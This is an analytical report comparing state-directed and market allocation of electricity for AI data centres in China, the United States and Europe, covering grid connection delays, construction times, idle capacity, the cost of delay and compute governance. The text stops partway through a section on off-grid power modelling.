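# State-Directed and Market Allocation of Electricity for AI Data Centres, and the Governance of Compute in Democracies

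## How data centres get electricity, and who decides

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. The largest need as much electricity as a city, so someone has to build power plants and lines, and someone has to decide who gets less power when supply falls short. In China, the government does much of this through its plans and state-owned companies. In the United States, private investors and regulated companies do most of it, guided by prices and contracts.

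The difference between state-directed and market allocation of electricity matters for two questions. The first is whether a state that directs its power supply gets AI computing built sooner than a market would. The second is whether electricity suppliers gain leverage over the most advanced computing, and whether democracies could use electricity to govern AI. Both depend on how a data centre gets power and the stages at which someone can refuse it.

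### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and the peak

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity is delivered at a given moment. One GW is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the amount of energy that one GW delivers in an hour. A thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's yearly consumption. Public discussion of AI tends to be about the amount of energy, but grid operators care at least as much about the rate, because supply has to match demand at every second. In Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, Wang Zesen, an engineer at a research institute under China's State Grid, says that once computing growth reaches the grid "the core issue is instantaneous power".

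A data centre also has two power figures. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and total power adds cooling and electrical losses. Engineers call the ratio of total to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. China's central agencies set a PUE target below 1.3 for new large data centres, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, and operators in key regions must meet the target to get approval.

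A campus with 1 GW of IT power and a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.3 draws 1.3 GW at full load. If it runs at 80 per cent of that on average, it uses 1.3 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 9.1 TWh, a year. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts the consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, so this campus would add just under 2 per cent. That global total is equivalent to an average draw of about 55 GW.

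A grid needs enough generating capacity to meet demand in its peak hour, usually on a very hot or very cold day. The reserve margin is the percentage by which capacity exceeds that peak. A grid with 115 GW of capacity and a peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15 per cent. If the campus connects and runs at full load during the peak, and nobody adds capacity, the margin drops to about 13.5 per cent.

A plant's rated output (its nameplate capacity) can be far above what it will deliver at the peak. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, adjusts for this using the share of rated output that PJM, the operator of the largest American grid, counts on from each type of plant: 95 per cent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. On those factors, covering the campus at the peak takes about 1.7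 GW of gas plants or 10 GW of solar panels without batteries, before adding any reserve. CSIS applied the factors to the whole American fleet and found that nameplate capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, while effective capacity had stagnated or even shrunk. CSIS concedes that the calculation is rough, since each grid operator uses its own factors, but the direction seems right, and it explains how a country can add a good deal of capacity and still be short of power.

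### From request to running chips

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage and crosses the transmission network to substations, where transformers lower the voltage before smaller distribution lines carry it to homes and shops. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* explains that loads above roughly 20 megawatts connect directly to the transmission network. RMI is an American energy non-profit, and it describes the US procedure, which varies by region.

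The developer of the 1.3 GW campus starts with an inquiry that gives the location, size, voltage and the date by which it wants power. It then makes a formal request, and the transmission owner does three studies. The feasibility study gives a rough cost and date, based on engineering judgement. The system impact study simulates the whole grid with the campus added, under the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as the summer and winter peaks, and finds which lines or transformers would overload. RMI regards this study as the critical step, because it determines what the utility must build and who pays. The facilities study turns the result into construction drawings. The developer then signs a connection agreement, often posting a large financial guarantee, and construction begins.

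The developer normally pays in full for grid construction that serves only the campus, such as a substation and a short line to it. The rest of the construction reinforces the wider network, sometimes far from the site. All grid customers usually share that cost, which is behind much of the American dispute over data centres and household bills.

Construction takes longer than the studies that come before it. Studies take 3 to 12 months at integrated utilities outside the regional power markets and 6 to 24 months at utilities inside them, according to slides from ESIG, an association of grid specialists. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cites American Transmission Company, which expects to spend 6 to 18 months on planning and study, then 18 to 60 months on construction where a line needs extending.

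Slow equipment delivery causes part of the delay. The IEA puts average delivery times at two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports the agency's survey of industry leaders, in which the largest transformers took up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, and cables took two to three years. Even so, the IEA names permits as the main cause of delay for transmission lines, particularly in advanced economies. A government can speed up permits by decree, but it has much less power over how quickly manufacturers deliver turbines.

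*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years. Some finished buildings are still waiting for a connection. Developers therefore look for ways round the grid. According to CSIS, xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site and accepted a much higher cost per unit of electricity. Because AI computing makes demand swing sharply, the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plants must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it needs. Developers of these sites must also wait in the same queue for turbines as other buyers.

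### Two meanings of allocation

According to RMI, the American connection process does not check whether enough power plants exist to serve the new load. The connection studies cover only the wires, and generation is arranged separately, through markets in some regions and utilities' long-term plans in others.

"Allocating electricity" can mean investing, which is deciding which plants and lines to build and where, or rationing, which is deciding who receives existing supply when there is too little for everyone. In state-directed allocation, a government or its companies make these decisions. In market allocation, private investors build and users obtain power in response to prices and contracts, under regulation. A country can direct one of these and leave the other to the market.

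The United States has mostly rationed electricity by making new customers wait. Large customers typically receive what Kahrl and Frick call firm service, in which the utility works out what it needs to supply them in every hour of the year, builds it, and recovers the cost. Power plants have long been able to connect sooner if they accept cuts, but customers have not had that option, so when capacity runs short, new customers join the grid connection queue. CSIS points to a less noticed form of rationing, in which utilities use new generation to replace old coal plants that close before they offer any to new data centres.

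The order of the queue is also an allocation rule. Under "first come, first served", developers rushed to submit early applications, some of them speculative, to hold a place. Song and colleagues describe a shift in Britain, Germany and Texas to "first ready, first served", which favours projects with land, money and firm plans. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have instead put socially important users at the front, including housing, hospitals, schools and defence. The Dutch government thus rations access by priority, although private companies build most of the country's power plants.

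### From command to market

No large power system today is run entirely by state command or entirely by the market. Of the three most relevant here, China's is closest to command. State-owned companies, chiefly State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power, control the transmission network, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter comes from the law firm Zhong Lun. New plants and lines must appear in national or provincial plans before anyone can apply for approval. Yet private firms may generate and sell electricity, and 64 per cent of consumption in 2025 went through market trading, with a target of 70 per cent by 2030. Industrial and commercial users connected at 10 kilovolts or more, including data centres, generally have to buy in the market.

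China's computing sector also mixes state planning with private investment. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, interprets the energy five-year plan released in June 2026 as treating computing as an electricity load for planners to place, preferably in western regions with surplus solar and wind power. Ma adds that China's big technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, reports that new data centres at the national computing hubs must now get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources, which was previously only a goal. But local governments also want private money. Chongqing's municipal government, in its plan for an energy and computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), sets a target for the city's volume of AI computing by 2027 and invites companies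 to help build a base in Xinjiang on market terms.

The United States alone covers much of the range from state-directed to market allocation. Public bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and many city utilities build or buy power for their own customers. Private regulated utilities serve territories without competitors, and state commissions approve their investments and prices. Elsewhere, independent companies build plants at their own risk and sell into wholesale markets, with Texas the purest case. These arrangements overlap. Kahrl and Frick compare a data centre in California, which might buy from a local public purchasing body, with one in Virginia, which would probably buy from the local utility. That utility could build a plant, sign a long-term contract, or buy capacity in PJM's market.

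The European Union is harder to classify because it has no single system. EU law opens generation and supply to competition and separates them from the running of the transmission network, while each member state chooses its own mix of energy sources. Several states, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Ireland, own their transmission network operators.

| Decision | China | United States | European Union |
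|---|---|---|---|
| Building power plants | State and private firms, within national and provincial plans; governments approve coal plants, while solar plants need only a filing | Private investors in competitive regions; utilities under state oversight, and public bodies, elsewhere | Mostly companies, within each state's energy policy |
| Building transmission lines | State grid companies; the national planning commission approves major lines between provinces | Utilities and regional operators plan; states grant most permits; the federal regulator approves how owners recover costs | National network operators, under national regulators |
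| Connecting a data centre | State grid companies, with efficiency and green-power rules from the centre | Transmission owner and local utility, historically under state rules | National or local network operators, under national rules |
| Setting prices | Trading for most business users; the planning commission sets grid charges | State commissions for most retail customers; markets or federal rules for wholesale power | Markets and contracts for energy; national regulators for grid charges |

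China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has the widest reach of any body in the table. It writes market rules, sets grid charges and approves the largest projects. It also manages the National Energy Administration, which licenses operators. According to Chambers, authorities must rule on a transmission project within 20 working days of accepting the application, or 40 for a complex one. That is very quick, but the period starts only after the project has been included in a plan.

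No American body has comparably broad authority. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states and wholesale markets. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a December 2025 order on data centres that share a site with a power plant asserted FERC's authority over the plant's connection and over transmission service, but left the terms of retail sale to the states. Connecting large customers to the grid does not fall clearly under either federal or state authority. According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, FERC had never claimed authority over such connections before June 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that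 FERC turned down most of PJM's plan in October, partly because cutting off large loads without matching new generation would intrude on the states. The operators filed new proposals the following month.

In Europe, the rules for connecting data centres vary by country. Besides the Dutch priority list, Song and colleagues describe an Irish rule, in force since December 2025, under which data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 10 megawatts) must provide generation on site or nearby. Denmark and the Netherlands had paused all new applications. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, recommends common technical requirements for large loads but does not decide who gets a connection.

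### Three measures of speed

People who say one system "builds faster" may mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another.

The most familiar measure is gigawatts of generating capacity added per year. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expected China to add more than 400 GW in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Kun, Executive Vice Chairman of China Electricity Council* (2026). That is nearly a third of total American generating capacity as counted by CSIS. But more than 300 GW of the addition was to be new energy, chiefly wind and solar, which supplies far less at peak demand than its rated capacity, and most of the output goes to users other than data centres. The figure measures a country's capacity to build, but gives little indication of when a particular data centre can switch on.

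Developers use the term "speed-to-power" for the time between committing to a site and drawing the electricity it needs, and CSIS found that they rank it well above price. Song and colleagues list average waits of ten years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, seven in Frankfurt, London and Virginia, five in Atlanta, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. The gap between Virginia and Dallas is as wide as many gaps between countries, so a national label such as "market" predicts rather little about the wait at a given site. Published waits are not strictly comparable, because some are counted from the first plans and others from a formal request.

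The third measure, compute running, comes closest to what the argument over AI is about. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips that are installed and running. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single Nvidia H100 chip. IT power is a useful but imperfect proxy because newer chips do more computing per watt, so a gigawatt can support very different amounts of compute. A powered building without chips has no compute. The IEA cites analysts who think that production of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. Once chip makers reach that limit, extra power plants may change where the servers go, but they cannot increase the number.

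### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing or steering AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. It focuses mainly on frontier compute, the largest concentrations of AI chips, which companies use to train and run the most capable models. Advocates base their case on the fact that chips, unlike software, are physical goods that inspectors can count and few firms can make. Electricity might also be a chokepoint, meaning a step that few control and users cannot easily avoid, because a large data centre needs either a grid connection or its own power plant. But this is far from clear, since a developer refused by one grid can try another or install gas generators. Governments already attach conditions to power, such as the Irish generation rule and the Chinese efficiency targets, but these concern the grid and energy use. A compute governance rule would make supply depend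 on what the operator does with the chips, for instance whether it reports large training runs or lets inspectors in.

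## The case that state direction builds faster

The argument that a state-directed power system builds AI capacity faster than a market does is nearly always about China. Chinese officials make this argument, and so do American executives, who use it to press Washington for faster permits and more support.

### The "electron gap"

In October 2025, OpenAI gave this argument its best-known phrase, the "electron gap." In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, compared the 429 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 GW that the United States added. Lehane warned that America could not keep its lead in AI while this gap lasted, and asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year. OpenAI's public statement, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, used the slogan "Electrons are the new oil."

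Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centres, has made the same case. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he asked whether developers outside China were counting on "magical electricity fairies". At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected the industry soon to make "more chips than we can turn on", except in China, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He also wrongly said that China installs more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. China added 543 GW from all sources in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). That is still more than ten times what the United States added in 2024.

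Chinese officials put more weight on coordination. In *Energy system rejig on AI demand*, Zheng (2026) reports that Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, promised in June 2026 to plan energy supply and computing sites together, matching the national computing hubs to renewable bases in the west. State media also compare China with America. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", the plank that limits how much a barrel can hold. Li attributes China's advantage to its unified grid and its 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry bulk power between regions.

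None of the Americans is asking for a Chinese system. In his letter, Lehane urges the federal government to shorten environmental reviews, speed up grid connections, and pay for part of the build-out through loans, grants and tax credits, including credits for AI data centres. OpenAI would benefit directly, so the letter is best read as lobbying, but its comparison could still be right.

The size of China's electricity system is weaker evidence that state direction builds faster than it looks. Tian and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, put Chinese generation in 2025 at 10,600 TWh, about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the American total. But Ritchie (2026) points out in *Does China have a huge electricity advantage over the United States?* that the United States generates far more per person. Industry also uses most of China's electricity, and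 a data centre cannot run on power that a smelter is already using. Speed depends on how much supply is free and whether more arrives before the next customer needs it.

### Building before the customer arrives

In an interview for *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, a Shanghai-based electricity consultant, argued that Chinese supply tends to arrive first because planners set the market's rules before anyone invests, so companies build in anticipation of demand.

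The process starts with five-year targets. *The 15th Five-Year Plan for the Development of a New-Type Energy System*, China's energy plan of June 2026, puts total generating capacity at 3,890 GW in 2025 and sets a target of 5,400 GW for 2030. Tian and Wen note that the increase of about 1,500 GW is larger than the installed capacity of the European Union. Planners label this target "anticipatory", meaning expected, while the target for total energy production is "binding". The capacity target is modest by recent standards, since it requires 300 GW a year, well below the 543 GW added in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 GW over five years. The target probably works as a floor, giving manufacturers, provinces and lenders confidence that building will continue.

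About 960 GW of the planned increase is wind and solar, according to PolicyCN's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption*. Under the PJM factors that CSIS used, this would count as about 125 GW of dependable supply if it were all solar and 326 GW if it were all wind. The remaining 550 GW or so, from sources such as coal, nuclear and hydropower, would probably count for more. The factors fit China only loosely, but even by this stricter count China plans to add hundreds of gigawatts of dependable supply in five years, while CSIS found stagnation in America.

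The grid companies then build lines and substations for the demand that planners expect. Guo reports in *China's State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years* that State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan (about $574 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40 per cent more than in the previous five years. Including China Southern Power Grid, the total is 5 trillion yuan. Yicai's *China's Two Power Grid Giants Ramp Up Fixed Asset Investment* reports that the two companies spent about 400 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that grid spending in the last five-year period was 24 per cent above the original plan.

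In China, electricity users as a whole pay for power lines through grid charges, so grid companies can recover their investment even if a line stands half-used for years. A grid company can therefore order transformers before a data centre developer signs a contract. In contrast, American investors, by Fishman's account, want their money back within three to five years, which is too soon for a power project that can take a decade to build and pay off. The Chinese state invests early and accepts that some projects will fail.

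The arrangement also saves developers effort. Liao Yu, of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance, estimates that Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each employ 200 to 300 people to secure energy, while Chinese computing companies may not need any energy specialists. Liao considers this a mixed blessing, and in Yicai's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) he compares the grid to a nanny who cooks so well that the family forgets how to cook.

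Fishman told Roytburg that the result is a national reserve margin that has never fallen below 80 to 100 per cent, against about 15 per cent on American regional grids. With that much spare capacity, China can treat data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply". Fishman's comparison seems too generous to China. A margin as high as his almost certainly counts wind and solar at or near full rated output, which American operators usually do not. Comparing total capacity with average demand is cruder but treats both countries alike. China's 3,890 GW is about 3.2 times its average demand, and the 1,318 GW that CSIS counts in the United States is about 2.6 times the American average. The real gap is somewhat wider than the gap between these ratios, because China's industrial demand is steadier than American air-conditioning demand and so has lower peaks relative to its average. China does have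 more spare capacity relative to demand, but its advantage is far smaller than the roughly sixfold one that Fishman's figures imply.

Demand growth may matter as much as planning. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity use in 2026 will rise by 5.5 per cent in China, or roughly 580 TWh, and by close to 2 per cent in the United States. China's National Energy Administration expects the country's computing centres to go from 170 TWh in 2025 to 800 TWh in 2030. That five-year increase is about what the whole Chinese economy would add in thirteen months at the 2026 rate. Gao Xing, a utilities analyst quoted by Global Neighbours, says two decades of flat demand led American companies to underinvest.

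Part of China's head start comes from growth in demand, which complicates the case for state direction. A country whose electricity use grows by 5 per cent a year needs a large construction industry whether the state or the market directs investment, and demand catches up with any surplus capacity before its owners are ruined. Comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of this growth from the effect of planning.

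### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Spare power in one province can be used in another only if transmission lines connect them. Fishman told CKGSB, a Chinese business school, that the best generating sites are "too far away" from the big consumers in the east and south. New lines will only partly solve this. The energy plan raises west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030, an increase of about a quarter, while generating capacity grows by nearly two-fifths.

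Chinese planners also move the demand for electricity. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which designates eight national computing hubs and steers data centres away from the crowded coast. Work that can tolerate a delay, such as training models or storing data, is meant to go west, while services that must answer users at once stay near them. Building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 per cent as much as in the east, according to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026).

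Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, is a showcase for the programme. Planners there decide how much computing to build based on the available power. The state-owned generator Datang opened a 500 MW solar plant at the city's cloud computing park in May 2026 and planned a 1.5 GW wind farm for the end of the year. Global Neighbours reports that the two projects should together bring the park's electricity price down to 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20 per cent below the local average. Datang's shares more than doubled in a month, and the company had to warn the market that it had invested only in the generation and ran no combined computing and power project.

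Private companies do some of this building. They account for half of the 105 projects the government has approved to supply green power directly to users, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*. The state's main role is to decide where computing should go and make sure power is available there.

The programme also serves the power system. Ma observes that the largest computing clusters are in the regions where operators have to switch off the most renewable output. Planners who choose sites to suit the grid could slow computing down, because those sites may not suit AI companies.

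### How long a Chinese data centre takes

Estimates of Chinese construction times differ by a factor of two. Everlyn and colleagues, who track more than 1,000 facilities, report that China routinely delivers 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. They attribute this speed to the near absence of power constraints, labour shortages and public protests, and to modular construction, in which factories make large sections of the building and crews assemble them on site.

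*Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes slower construction at one campus in Inner Mongolia. The group dates each stage from satellite images and looks for signs such as spinning cooling-tower fans to tell whether a building is running. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. On average, the buildings took about two years from the start of shell construction to operation at roughly full capacity. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days, or 18 months.

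The two findings probably measure different things. A developer usually "delivers" a data centre when it hands over a building with power and cooling, ready for servers. Epoch AI counts until the servers are running, which can be much later. One Horinger building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not appear to be fully operational until May 2026. Installing the servers takes up part of such a gap (Epoch AI allows three months for it), and slow delivery of chips or cooling equipment may lengthen the gap further. The samples also differ, because Everlyn and colleagues describe normal practice across the industry, while Epoch AI describes two sites of a single company that depends on scarce Chinese chips.

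Global Neighbours gives a range of 8 to 24 months for a large Chinese computing centre, which covers both results. Chinese builders seem to be perhaps a year faster than the 18 to 36 months that Song and colleagues report. It is less clear how much of that difference is due to the state. Modular construction is a private-sector technique. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, was using its third-generation design in 2014, and American builders are now adopting the method at scale. The absence of protest, however, has much to do with the political system.

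### Where Chinese data centres wait

Connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China", Fishman told Bloomberg in early 2026. Wang Zesen, the State Grid engineer who stressed instantaneous power, described long waits in November. Local governments in northern Hebei, the area around Beijing that his institute serves, can attract a project and start construction quickly, he said, but connecting it to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes "at least three to five years". Developers wait about as long in Atlanta and less time in Dallas.

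Both accounts can be true. A developer who builds where the grid company already has a substation with spare capacity gets power almost at once. When a cluster outgrows that substation, the next developer has to wait for a new one, which takes years even in China. China's advantage comes from building early, and it lasts only as long as planners correctly predict where demand will appear.

China's planners have had to make these guesses while demand was growing quickly. Electricity use at the eight national computing hubs grew by about 40 per cent a year over three years, according to Yicai. In Datong, an old coal-mining city west of Beijing, computing used 6 TWh in 2025, more than the local coal industry, and makes up 26 per cent of the load on the city's grid. In Gui'an, in the south-western province of Guizhou, the authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's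 grid capacity.

The big eastern cities have a harder problem, because much of their computing cannot move west. Chatbots have to answer users quickly, and companies need engineers and customers close by. Cost can rule out a move too, since a company that saves one dollar on western electricity may spend two on the network connection. Even training is hard to move, because its datasets are so large that companies sometimes send hard drives by road. Data centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen therefore continue to strain grids that rely heavily on coal. The energy plan aims for eastern regions to meet 70 per cent of the growth in their energy use from local production by 2030, which implies that planners do not expect western power to be enough.

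Some hubs are close enough to Beijing to take work from it. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is only 300 kilometres away, and a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, which is fast enough for most services. Hubs in the far west are mostly too distant.

### Idle buildings and rival provinces

The most serious evidence against Chinese planning is the number of data centres that are nearly empty. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, puts utilisation at some western sites as low as 20 to 30 per cent, against a policy goal of more than 60 per cent. Global Neighbours reports that some centres reach 80 per cent immediately, while others remain at 10 to 20 per cent for years.

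These percentages are hard to interpret because utilisation can mean either the share of racks that hold servers or how hard the servers work, and reports do not always specify which. About 76 per cent of racks in Horinger's district are occupied, so a western location does not guarantee failure. Any national rate also depends on total data centre capacity, and Everlyn and colleagues report that estimates of China's total differ by a factor of fifteen. Their own count is a little over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026.

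Everlyn and colleagues also found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Chinese landlords built most of their older facilities for many small tenants, while AI companies want very large blocks of capacity in one place. Much of the empty space therefore does not suit AI companies. This makes it weaker evidence of low demand for AI, but the money spent on it was still wasted.

Rivalry between provinces made the waste worse. Local officials earn promotion partly by attracting investment, so they offered data centres subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Shaanxi, which was not one of the eight hubs, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Cities then handed out vouchers to subsidise computing, but Beijing and Shanghai gave better terms than most western cities, which pulled customers back east. Guizhou, the programme's showcase province, has not made a profit on its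 data centres. Xi Jinping eventually rebuked officials for all investing in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

Beijing responded by barring new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50 per cent of capacity. A single planner would presumably have avoided some of this duplication, but in China the central government sets directions and dozens of local governments compete to follow them, often with borrowed money. The result resembles a speculative boom in a market, except that governments bear more of the losses.

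Surplus power has not always been used either. In the worst cases, wind and solar operators in western China still have to discard more than 30 per cent of their output, according to The Strategist, and afternoon prices in Shandong and Sichuan have fallen below zero when there is too much sun and wind. Beijing Review, citing the IEA, says coal supplies about 70 per cent of the electricity that Chinese data centres use. Moving computing west has reduced this mismatch but is far from ending it.

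### The price of never waiting

Defenders of the system reply that never having to wait for power requires spare capacity. In Fishman's account, the state expects some projects to fail and tolerates this so that supply is ready when needed. If AI demand outgrew the new renewable projects, idle coal plants could cover the difference, which Fishman called "not preferable" but "doable".

Cost estimates support building power plants and lines ahead of demand. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt, while a new gas plant costs a few million dollars per megawatt. An AI company with finished servers and no electricity therefore loses far more than a grid company with an idle plant. Power equipment also lasts for decades, and at the present rate of demand growth China would use up a 10 per cent surplus in about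 two years.

The reply is much less convincing for the data centres themselves. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years as better ones come out, so servers that sit unused in 2026 will be worth little when customers arrive in 2029. An empty shell keeps its value longer, but only if AI companies want its location and design.

According to China Daily (2026), Chinese data centres pay about 3 US cents per kWh, roughly a third of the American price. That is close to the 0.19 yuan at which the cheapest western solar projects sell their output, but well below the 0.36 yuan, or about 5 cents, that even Zhongwei expects to offer. Some data centres do pay less than the going rate, because the government has subsidised up to half the electricity bill of those that use Chinese chips since November 2025.

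Ordinary heavy industry gets no such bargain. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* reports that energy-intensive companies in the European Union paid more than twice the American electricity price in 2025 and nearly 50 per cent more than the Chinese one, which implies that Chinese companies paid about a third more than American ones. Cheap American gas explains part of that difference, so the cost of China's spare capacity cannot explain all of it. But Chinese factories pay the grid charges that finance building ahead of demand, whether or not a data centre ever uses the lines.

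## The case that markets build faster when speed pays

An AI company waiting for power loses far more money than the power would cost. That fact supports Chinese planning, but defenders of market allocation also use it to argue that such a company will outbid other electricity users or pay for its own power plant. Suppliers then have good reason to build quickly, and no planner has to guess where demand will appear.

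In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power in America is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky gives the reasoning in a later Epoch guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. American generation stagnated while demand was flat, so Ostrovsky expects supply to grow once demand does. CSIS starts from the opposite premise, that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity.

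### What a delay costs

A site that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours). At 8 cents per kWh, its electricity costs about $0.7 billion a year.

The chips and buildings cost much more than the electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction and IT equipment for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion for 1.2 GW, or about $27 billion per GW. Suppose that IT equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost and lasts five years, that everything else lasts twenty, and that capital costs 8 per cent a year. For each GW, the IT equipment then loses $4 billion in value each year and the rest of the site about $0.3 billion, while financing adds $2.1 billion. The owner bears this total of about $6.5 billion a year, nine times the electricity bill, whether or not the site has power.

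Doubling the electricity price would cost an extra $3.5 billion over the chips' five-year life. An idle site loses that much in six and a half months, so a company facing a longer wait should accept the doubled price.

This calculation overstates the cost of delay in one respect, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and a company that learns of a delay early enough can order them later. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt American site over twelve years. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and those earnings are worth less if a delay makes them arrive later. The table gives some of the results.

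| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Value lost over its life ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Turbine price doubles (sites with on-site power) | 168 |
| Natural gas price doubles (sites with on-site power) | 20 |

In the model, a six-month delay loses $353 million. By interpolation between that and the one-year figure, a doubled electricity price costs as much as a delay of about nine months. The two methods thus give similar break-even delays, both far shorter than the multi-year waits many developers face. A company training its own models would probably pay even more to avoid a delay, because a late start also holds back its next model.

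By the same figures, the low price of China's electricity seems to matter less than how quickly it is supplied. A price 6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, roughly the gap that China Daily reported, would save the 1 GW site about $0.5 billion a year, which the site would earn in eight days.

Events so far partly support the market case. In June 2025, Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan to support large computing centres. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and that most of the ten countries they compared take two to three years. But the fastest, at 22 months, was the United Arab Emirates, where state-owned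 companies dominate the power sector, so speed seems to depend on more than who directs the investment.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI showed how quickly a company can move if it does not wait for the grid. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), its Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. It planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded the transmission lines, and to keep the turbines for emergencies. xAI had reportedly heard that the project would take two years, but it had 140 megawatts running in 122 days.

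Other developers have copied the use of on-site generation as a bridge. Abilene started on its own gas plant and will add a grid connection as it grows. Works in Progress reports that 62 per cent of data centres are considering some form of off-grid power, although the grid is more reliable and, on average, cheaper. The extra expense does not deter them because, as the table above shows, even a doubling of turbine prices costs less than a three-month delay.

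Some of the burden fell on people who had no part in the deal. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed some before it had permits. In an analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Part of xAI's speed therefore came from skipping steps that protect residents.

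The method also gets slower as more companies use it. Horton (2026) reports in *AI is going to run out of power* that portable turbines now take longer to obtain. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, doubts that such workarounds can keep up with AI's growth.

### Off-grid power across the United States

In November, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues tested how widely off-grid power would pay (*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, 2026). They modelled a site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, which needs about 131 megawatts of power equipment, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States.

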